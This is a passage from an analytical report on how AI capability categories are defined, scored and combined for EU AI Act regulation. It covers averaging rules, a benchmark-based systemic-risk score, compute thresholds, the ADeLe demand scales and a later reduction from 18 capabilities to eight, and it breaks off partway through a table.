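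The length of the list also changes how much one weak score matters. If the regulator had kept all 14 abilities and the model scored 5 on thirteen of them and 1 on the last, the arithmetic mean would be about 4.7, the geometric mean 4.5 and the harmonic mean 3.9, all well above their values with four abilities. A rule that requires a pass on everything, as with DeepMind's ten faculties, has the opposite effect, because each added category is another chance to fail. A regulator therefore shouldn't choose the number of categories before deciding how to combine the scores.

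### Trying the rules on fifteen models

Burden and colleagues applied the averages to 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's LLaMA family and four small models that had learned from the outputs of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All are now far behind the best available. Each domain score is the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Eight models had an average of at least 3:

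| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold met (of 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
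| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |

At these four thresholds, the choice of average makes no difference to any model, so Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest. The averages agree because the stricter formulas penalise uneven scores, and each model's scores were similar across the four domains. Cutting the list from 14 abilities probably helped keep the scores even. If the list had included navigation or sensorimotor interaction, most of these models would have scored very low on that ability, and their harmonic means would have fallen sharply.

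The threshold matters much more. Eight of the 15 models qualify at a threshold of 3 or 3.5, four at 4 and only one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a value, but they say that 4 fits the legal standard of "competent" performance and includes models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table and just misses, while a small model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) qualifies. Perhaps the four domains favour models trained to reason step by step, and a list that included factual knowledge would have ranked the models differently.

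A score of 4 is also hard to interpret in human terms. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale so that one person in 10 can do a task at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. On that scale, one person in 10,000 could do a level 4 task, which is a strict reading of "competently". The scores in the table are not calibrated this way, so a regulator who adopted this calibration would need to choose the threshold again.

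Burden and colleagues suggest a pass rule of perhaps three domains out of four, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. They found that changing the required number of passes by one could reverse the answer for several models whose scores were close together. However, that test used six scales, because comprehension and expression are scored separately, as are logical and quantitative reasoning. A model that is weak at both kinds of reasoning and strong at everything else passes three domains out of four (75%) but only four scales out of six (67%). Whether it meets a 70% requirement therefore depends on whether domains or scales are counted.

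### One score for the most advanced models

The AI Act sets stricter duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, protecting it from theft or misuse, and reporting serious incidents. A model can fall into this group by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regulator applying this definition has to rank models against one another, and a ranking needs only one number per model.

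*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) derives that number from benchmark scores, without sorting the benchmarks into cognitive categories. It proposes six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam; GPQA-diamond, questions that can take an expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH; and three tests of programming and machine-learning work. The worked example covers 33 models and uses only four of these benchmarks, with HumanEval as the one programming test.

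They combine the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In the example, this sum captures 69% of the variation. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an illustrative borderline model. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that score. Once adjusted for the spread of scores on each benchmark, the four weights are almost equal, so a plain average would produce a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend this kind of simplification for a regulator who wants something easier to explain.

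Many models would need fewer than four tests. In the proposed procedure, testing ends if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and the regulator presumes that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. In the example, 19 of the 33 models would have needed only this test.

Removing benchmarks changes the ranking only slightly. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro, about 23 of the 528 possible pairs among 33 models reversed order. In the worst case they tried, with two benchmarks left, about 53 pairs reversed, or one in ten. This is good evidence that the general ranking is stable, but the legal decision depends on the models closest to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and a modest change in the benchmarks could move it across the threshold.

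A single exam can also give a badly wrong result. DeepSeek-R1 finished near the bottom of the table because it kept running out of space before answering. With a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro, it would have failed at the first stage. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the fault and describe the example as a proof of concept, but the error shows why a regulator would want a second measurement before excusing a model from safety duties.

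The score also has to change as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the borderline model every six months. They used GPT-4o as the borderline model because their data came from February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They also suspected that HumanEval could no longer separate the leading models. Benchmarks also have to suit the risk being assessed. As they point out, a coding test would not help assess a model's capabilities in biology, so an evaluator concerned about biology would need a separate measure even if one score captured most of the variation between models.

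### The test the Commission adopted

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) identify a general-purpose model by how much computation went into training it and what kind of output it produces, not by cognitive categories. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission considers it "not feasible" to list precisely which capabilities such a model must have, because the models and their uses vary so much.

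The number comes from a remark in the Act that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Burden and colleagues use a common approximation for training computation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

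The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. Its main advantage is that companies can estimate it fairly easily, which matters because many small firms need to know whether the law applies to them. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had also called benchmarks "still too immature" to provide reliable criteria, and proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission later raised the threshold tenfold, after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models it wanted to regulate.

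In its reasoning about outputs, the Commission singles out language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, so they have a wider range of capabilities than other models. But a company does not have to test for any of these three abilities.

The Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Deciding such cases still requires judging the model's range of abilities, and the Commission has not provided a list for doing so. The four domains could help here, although no one is required to use them.

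The two approaches can give different answers for the same model. LLaMA-3.1-405B easily meets the Commission's criterion, because a model with 405 billion parameters would pass 10²³ FLOP after about 41 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number in the one-billion-parameter example. But it falls 0.27 short on Burden and colleagues' test with a threshold of 4. A lawmaker who wants to cover every widely usable language model would prefer the Commission's answer, which the cognitive test could match only with a lower threshold.

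According to the Joint Research Centre, the expert pool's work informed the Commission's guidelines, and the six resulting studies came out in October 2025, three months after the guidelines. The Commission has left itself room to use benchmarks in future but has so far kept the computation test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold. The test now has consequences for providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

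The Act also uses computation as the first test for systemic risk, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. A provider can contest this by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission expects the evidence to include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not specify which benchmarks to use or which abilities they should cover. A company whose model is strong at programming and weak elsewhere could therefore choose evidence that makes the model look ordinary, and the Commission's staff would have to decide which missing results to request. More detailed criteria may take time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February in which the Commission prioritized reviewing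 the computation threshold and listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items it could set aside.

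## Turning categories into scales and testing what they predict

A category such as logical reasoning is of little use to a regulator or safety assessor until someone can say how much of it a question requires and how much of it a system has. For this, Burden and colleagues recommended ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which places questions and systems on the same 18 scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in 2026. Zhou and colleagues used the scales to predict which questions a system would answer correctly, then repeated the predictions with shorter and quite different lists of categories.

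### From seven abilities to eighteen scales

Zhou and colleagues started from Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities, kept seven that apply to systems working only with text, and split the three that had separable parts. They divided comprehension and expression into two scales, because a question can require a system to understand a hard passage and then answer with a single letter. They also divided quantitative and logical reasoning into two, and metacognition, which covered several rather different things, into three. They left the other four abilities whole, which made 11 scales that they call "elemental".

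| Broad category | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Attention and scan |
| Comprehension and expression | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Mind modelling and social cognition |
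| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning |
| Spatial reasoning and navigation | Spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous demands | Atypicality; volume |

The elemental scales could not explain why a system passes a physics exam and fails a law exam, so Zhou and colleagues added five areas of knowledge. They also added two demands that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or something close to it, is to have appeared online or in textbooks. A system may answer a familiar question from memory. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy additions marked as a single question offer more chances for a slip than one addition, but don't require better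 arithmetic.

A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options and 100% for a good open-ended one. Unlike the other 18, it describes the format of the question and doesn't correspond to any ability of the system.

Zhou and colleagues settled on 18 scales through several rounds of discussion, not by calculation, and they remark that specialities of knowledge are endless. They counted two scales as distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Two pairs of scales correlated above 0.8 in their data, but under this rule that is no reason to merge them. They left out working memory and processing speed because they think these are not very informative about AI systems.

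### The Sally-Anne task on two scales

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 to "5+", with three examples of each. The rubric for mind modelling is as follows.

| Level | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with other minds | Solving a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Noticing or imitating others | Copying the buttons someone presses on a vending machine |
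| 2 | A basic intuition about behaviour | Seeing that a person cracking a coconut wants the food inside |
| 3 | Attributing a particular belief, wish or feeling | Telling a colleague some news, knowing that they have not heard it |
| 4 | Reasoning explicitly about beliefs and feelings | The Sally-Anne task |
| 5+ | Combining the beliefs and intentions of several people | Leading a negotiation between parties who misjudge one another |

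In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and reaching it requires separating Sally's false belief from one's own knowledge. The task is at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A syllogism that links five abstract categories is at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling.

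Zhou and colleagues want level 4 to mean the same on every scale. Their rule is that a question belongs at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people would include at least one correct answer 95% of the time. If *p* is the share of people who can answer, this requires

1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95.

At level 4 the group has 10,000 people, and *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The rule, which Zhou and colleagues call a rule of thumb, fits the knowledge scales fairly well, since they modelled those levels on stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. But it clearly fails for mind modelling, since most children can pass the Sally-Anne task by about the age of five. Level 4 on the quantitative scale, by contrast, includes using calculus to find the volume of a solid. An evaluator can compare two systems on one scale, but should not conclude that a system with 4 for mind modelling and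 3 for quantitative reasoning is better at mind modelling.

### A language model as the rater

Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. The model received one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned step by step and then gave a whole-number score from 0 to 5.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three of them rating each question. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. Zhou and colleagues then measured agreement with r_WG, an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. By convention, values above 0.7 are good. Agreement among the human raters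 averaged 0.83 before discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the final human ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Under the standard formula, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83. The human raters had also written or helped refine the method, so outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

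Raters can also agree on a wrong score. One question in the sample, taken from a logic exam, asks what must follow if a celebrity will suffer from gossip whether she denies it or stays silent. Both the human group and GPT-4o rated it 5 for mind modelling, but the answer follows from the two premises without any insight into the celebrity's mind. GPT-4o answered it correctly. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues concede that in such cases both raters may be mistaken or the scales may be missing something.

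GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the systems under test, so the same blind spots could have affected its ratings and its answers. Zhou and colleagues looked for a link between the questions it misrated and the questions it got wrong. Averaged over the scales, the correlation was −0.06, close to zero. On single scales it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each scale had only about 50 questions, so these figures are too noisy to prove or rule out a bias. Replacing the rater is a better test. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and its ratings gave similar predictions. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, reached 0.74, and its ratings gave somewhat worse predictions.

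### Reading an ability off a curve

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which were published or presented in 2024. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75% and whose answers a language model could mark. They began with 21,996 questions and removed those that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the original, along with those on which their two automatic markers disagreed. The remaining 16,108 make up the ADeLe battery. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on it, the same ones Burden and colleagues used to try out their averaging rules.

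Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B has mastered. A question that needs level 3 in natural science and level 5 in mathematics is poor evidence, because the model could fail on the mathematics. Almost no questions require only natural science, so Zhou and colleagues use every question that requires no other ability at a higher level than the one they are measuring. For natural science, this leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions.

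They then plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve, of the kind used in the earlier capability formula, called the model's characteristic curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, that level is 4.3.

Unlike a benchmark score, this figure doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If the battery contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. The calculation also uses only the model's own results, so adding newer systems to the study doesn't change the figure.

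Ability scores above 5 are less certain because the rubrics stop at level 5. Zhou and colleagues complete the curve by assuming that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight in the fit as all the observed levels together. This hardly affects the score of a weak model, but the score of a model like OpenAI's o1, which still often succeeded at level 5, depends partly on where the assumed zero lies.

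The compromise over mixed questions also becomes harder to avoid as a list grows. Eighteen scales of six levels give 6¹⁸ combinations of demands, or about 100 trillion, and each additional scale multiplies that number by six. No test battery could include an example of each, so a longer list leaves more combinations untested.

### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than it needs of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it has only 2 of the second and the question requires 4. They therefore predict that the system will fail and can explain why. They can also consider how the result would change if the system had more of the second ability or the question required less of it.

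This comparison is hard to turn into a probability. One method in the supplement subtracts each demand from the matching ability, which here gives 1, −2, 3 and 2. It then converts each gap into a chance of success using the capability formula with the steepness a set to 1, which gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and averages the results. Ignoring the chance of a correct guess, the arithmetic mean is 67% and the geometric mean is 52%, and neither is a confident prediction of failure.

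A longer list makes this worse, as it did with Burden and colleagues' averages. If the system falls two levels short of the demand on one of 18 scales and exceeds it by two levels on the other 17, the geometric mean is about 79%. An evaluator who uses a long list therefore needs to combine the scales in a way that lets one serious weakness decide the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor receives only the 19 numbers that describe a question and learns from past results how likely the model is to succeed. They used a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A tree can learn that a particular model fails questions that demand a lot of logical reasoning, whatever their other demands are.

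### Familiar questions, new tasks and new benchmarks

Two measures describe the quality of such predictions. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The second, calibration error, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If the predictor gives a model a 70% chance of success on each question in a group, and the model succeeds on 68% of them, the gap for that group is 0.02.

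Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two that read the text of the question instead of its ratings. One used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained for the purpose. In the easiest test, the predictor had already seen other questions from the same tasks. A harder test withheld whole tasks, and the hardest withheld whole benchmarks. Withholding benchmarks is considerably harder than withholding tasks because one benchmark can contain several related tasks. MMLU-Pro, for example, supplies 14 of the 63 tasks, one for each subject area, so a predictor that has never seen its law questions may still have learned from its history questions.

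| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

The table gives AUROC with calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the trained Llama ranks questions as well as the ratings do. On new benchmarks it does much worse than the ratings, and the word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. Apparently both had learned features of particular tests that did not carry over. The ratings are also better calibrated in all three tests. Training the rating-based predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version,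 though these figures exclude rating the questions.

A safety assessor would be most interested in the last column, but its average combines different results for different kinds of model. AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the battery has too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If so, predictions for current systems, which are far stronger than o1, would degrade more unless somebody added harder questions.

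Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of work that the company's own researchers took part in, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is not a share of correct predictions and was measured on familiar tasks rather than new ones.

### What each added category buys

Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on shorter lists. One has 11 "broad" dimensions: the seven original abilities, a single score for knowledge, and the three extraneous measures (including unguessability). A broad dimension that covers several scales takes the highest of their ratings. These 11 dimensions are different from the 11 elemental scales, which exclude knowledge and the extraneous measures. Another list keeps the six measures that contributed most to the predictions: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability,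 knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information.

They also tried other people's categories. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify educational goals, has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The rater assigned each question to one level. Miller and Tang list six types of task: summarising, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and retrieving information. The rater marked each type as present or absent for each question. The simplest alternative had no categories, and GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

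| List | Numbers per question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Full set without extraneous measures | 16 | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Broad dimensions | 11 | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most useful measures | 6 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Extraneous measures alone | 3 | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Generic difficulty | 1 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
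| Bloom | 1 | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang | 6 | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

The AUROC figures are from the *Nature* version and differ from the preprint's by up to 0.001. For generic difficulty, Bloom, and Miller and Tang, the supplement's captions appear to swap new tasks with new benchmarks, and the table above corrects for this.

An AUROC gain of 0.001 means that the predictor correctly orders one more of every 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure. Dividing the gains by the number of measures added gives a rough estimate of how much each measure improves prediction.

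| Step | Extra pairs per 1,000 for each added measure: familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 6 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| From 6 to 11 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| From 11 to 19 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |

The six measures are narrow scales and the 11 are mostly broad ones, so the lists are not nested. These figures are therefore averages between different lists, not the value of any particular category. Adding measures still clearly brings diminishing returns. On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating achieves about 81% of the full set's advantage over guessing, and six measures achieve 98%.

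The choice of rater and prediction method matters more than the number of measures. On new benchmarks, when the measures are cut from 19 to six, the predictor gets 5 fewer pairs right in every 1,000. Keeping all 19 but using DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the rater reduces the number by 8. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted demands, reduces it by 37. An evaluator with limited time would probably gain more from improving the ratings and the predictor than from writing a twentieth rubric.

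For some models, the shorter lists gave better predictions. On new benchmarks, AUROC for o1 was 0.710 with the full set, 0.725 with the broad dimensions and 0.737 with the six measures. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.826 to 0.816 and 0.814 across the same three sets. When Zhou and colleagues added measures one at a time, starting with the most useful, the predictions stopped improving after about eight, particularly on unfamiliar material. They suggest overfitting as a reason, because a predictor with more inputs can fit patterns that hold only in the benchmarks it was trained on.

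All this seems to favour a list of six to eight, but it is hard to know which to include. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs after seeing how much each measure contributed in this battery, and the ranking depended on the models. Logical reasoning came second for the Llama family but was not in the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they picked measures at random, short lists predicted noticeably worse. Someone assessing a new kind of system could therefore rate the questions against a long list first and shorten it once there are results.

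The ranking also depends on which questions are in the battery. Mind modelling contributed least of the 19 measures, but most of the questions don't involve it, so the predictor had little chance to use it. The same applies to social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge and spatial reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues warn against removing any of them on this evidence. A list designed purely for prediction would drop mind modelling, but a safety assessor worried about manipulation should keep it and look for questions that require it.

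### Why six categories did worse than one number

Miller and Tang's six task types predicted worse than the single difficulty rating in every test, while six of ADeLe's own measures predicted much better. Both sets have six members, so the number of categories cannot explain the difference. A task type describes the kind of work a question involves but not how hard it is. "Retrieving information", for example, covers both the capital of France and an obscure point of maritime law. Adding the difficulty rating raised AUROC on familiar tasks from 0.659 to 0.757 for the six types and from 0.659 to 0.765 for Bloom's level.

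The comparison is not entirely fair to the alternatives, however. ADeLe grades each demand from 0 to 5, whereas the task types were marked only yes or no, and Bloom's six levels were reduced to a single number. Part of ADeLe's advantage must come from the grading. A fairer test would also grade summarising or reviewing from 0 to 5. It would include more questions that involve such work, because knowing whether a task involves reviewing an email does little to improve predictions on a battery made up largely of exam questions.

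Zhou and colleagues wrote a full rubric for generic difficulty, with examples for each level. GPT-4o's ratings were less predictive when it used this rubric than when it was simply asked how hard the question was (0.704 against 0.729 on familiar tasks). A detailed rubric may make ratings easier to explain, but it doesn't necessarily make them more predictive.

On familiar tasks, a predictor using only the three extraneous measures (how unusual, how long and how guessable a question was) did slightly better than one using the question's difficulty (0.742 against 0.729). A good part of what separates success from failure on these benchmarks thus has little to do with the abilities they are supposed to measure. The advantage vanished on new benchmarks, where the extraneous measures alone scored only 0.644. But adding them to the other 16 measures still gained 16 pairs in 1,000 there, eight times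 the gain from expanding 11 dimensions to 19.

### What a longer list explains

Dividing capabilities finely can help diagnose a model's failures as well as predict them. A single difficulty rating can show that a model will probably fail a question, but not what the model lacks or what might help.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with benchmarks that researchers had cited for and against the claim that language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems are rated level 3 for reasoning demand and most of the hard ones level 4, which is about where this model's abilities lie. The other demands change much less between the halves. So the drop reflects reasoning, but a modest increase in difficulty can produce it.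 A much weaker or much stronger model would show a smaller drop.

RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, gave a different result. Models did worse on the version that asks for proofs than on the one that asks for numerical answers, which RIMO attributes to weaker mathematical reasoning. But according to the ratings, the two versions require similar amounts of reasoning, while the proofs require far more verbal expression and somewhat more metacognition. The two versions were also marked differently. Someone using a list of capabilities without a category for expression could easily have made the same mistake.

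The ratings can also reveal benchmarks that don't measure an ability as well as claimed. MATH500, which developers often use as evidence of reasoning, mostly requires reasoning at levels 2 and 3, so a system can score high on it and still fail at level 4. A Chinese civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so an evaluator who used it for the "logical reasoning" line of a capability profile would be measuring a mixture of abilities.

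The models' profiles separate two kinds of progress. Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling, even in some of the small versions. The broad dimensions would have obscured part of this pattern because they give only one score for all of metacognition. The gain in mind modelling is the least certain finding because it rests on only about 300 questions.

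### Questions missing from the battery

Every question in the battery consists of text and has an answer that a language model can mark. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that call for long passages or allow several good answers, so the battery hardly tests verbal expression. It includes no images or robots, and few questions that resemble the work of an agent, which has to act, see what happens and adjust. An ADeLe profile therefore mostly describes how a system answers exam questions. The tests on new benchmarks do not show whether it also predicts success on a task lasting several days, because those benchmarks are made of exam questions too.

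The battery also has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the existing rubrics and writing a second set that runs from 5 to 10+, which raters would apply only to questions rated 5+ on the first. Ratings below 5 would not change, so an evaluator could still compare a new system with the original 15.

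## Checking that categories can be told apart: from eighteen to eight

Zhou and colleagues kept any two of ADeLe's scales apart if a question could in principle separate them. To measure both abilities, though, an evaluator needs a battery that contains such questions. In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues checked how many capabilities their own battery could separate, starting with the Cambridge list of 18 and ending with eight.

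They took the 18 from psychology and cognitive science, choosing capabilities that matter to most kinds of work:

- **Memory:** episodic (past events), semantic (facts), procedural (how to do things) and prospective (remembering to do what one had planned).
- **Control:** working memory, attention and inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, and planning.
- **Objects and space:** perception and pattern recognition, functional perception (seeing what something can be used for), spatial reasoning and navigation, and object permanence (knowing that things out of sight still exist).
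- **Social:** theory of mind, emotion perception and empathy, and language.
- **General:** mental simulation, metacognition and causal reasoning.

They wrote a rubric for each capability, with levels from 0 to 5 as in ADeLe, and collected 19,576 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The questions include spatial puzzles, medical questions, 2,000 planning problems and stories that test theory of mind.

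### Where two raters disagree

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question on all 18 capabilities, making about 350,000 judgements each. Prunty and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with two statistics. Rank correlation is 1 if both raters put the questions in the same order, from least to most demanding, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Weighted kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A capability failed if it scored below 0.30 on both statistics.

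| Capability | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa | Ratings within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (highest correlation) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 88% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 0.33 | 77% |
| Mental simulation | 0.38 | 0.37 | 78% |
| Attention and inhibitory control (dropped) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (dropped) | −0.03 | 0.15 | 82% |

Sixteen capabilities passed. The exact threshold matters little, because there is a wide gap between the two that failed and the rest. A threshold of 0.40 would also have removed working memory and mental simulation.

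The last column of the table is a poor guide to how well the raters agreed. Prunty and colleagues take it as a sign that disagreements were small, because the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for every capability they kept. But the figure was also above 74% for the two capabilities they dropped. If both raters give nearly every question a 1 or a 2, they will rarely be more than one level apart, even if they completely disagree about which questions are harder.

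These two capabilities may have failed more because of the questions than because of the rubrics. Written exam questions seldom require remembering to do something later, and almost all of them take some attention, so the raters may have had little evidence to judge by. An evaluator who wants to test prospective memory, which an agent needs, for example, to carry out an instruction hours after receiving it, would need tasks that last long enough to require it.

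High agreement is also weaker evidence when both raters are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The study covered answers to exam questions rather than ratings, but two model raters could share a misreading of a rubric in the same way. Prunty and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that model raters match human experts. Low agreement is therefore a stronger reason to drop a category than high agreement is to trust one.

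### Merging categories whose demands rise and fall together

For the 16 remaining capabilities, Prunty and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores. The demands were strongly correlated, because a hard question tended to score high on many capabilities. They grouped the most similar capabilities using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each capability in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups.

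In an invented example, the correlation is 0.8 between planning and mental simulation, 0.2 between planning and theory of mind, and 0.3 between mental simulation and theory of mind. The distance between two categories is 1 minus their correlation, so the distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. Planning and mental simulation are closest, so they join first, at a distance of 0.2. Under one common rule, the distance from this pair to theory of mind is the average of 0.8 and 0.7, so all three join at 0.75. The evaluator chooses the distance at which to stop joining categories. Stopping at 0.1 leaves three groups, stopping at 0.5 leaves two, and stopping at 0.8 leaves one.

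Prunty and colleagues stopped at 0.5, which left eight groups.

| Group | Original capabilities | Share of questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; perception and pattern recognition | 100% |
| Language | Language | 100% |
| Semantic memory | Semantic memory | 99% |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning and navigation | 94% |
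| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; functional perception | 92% |
| Episodic memory | Episodic memory | 50% |
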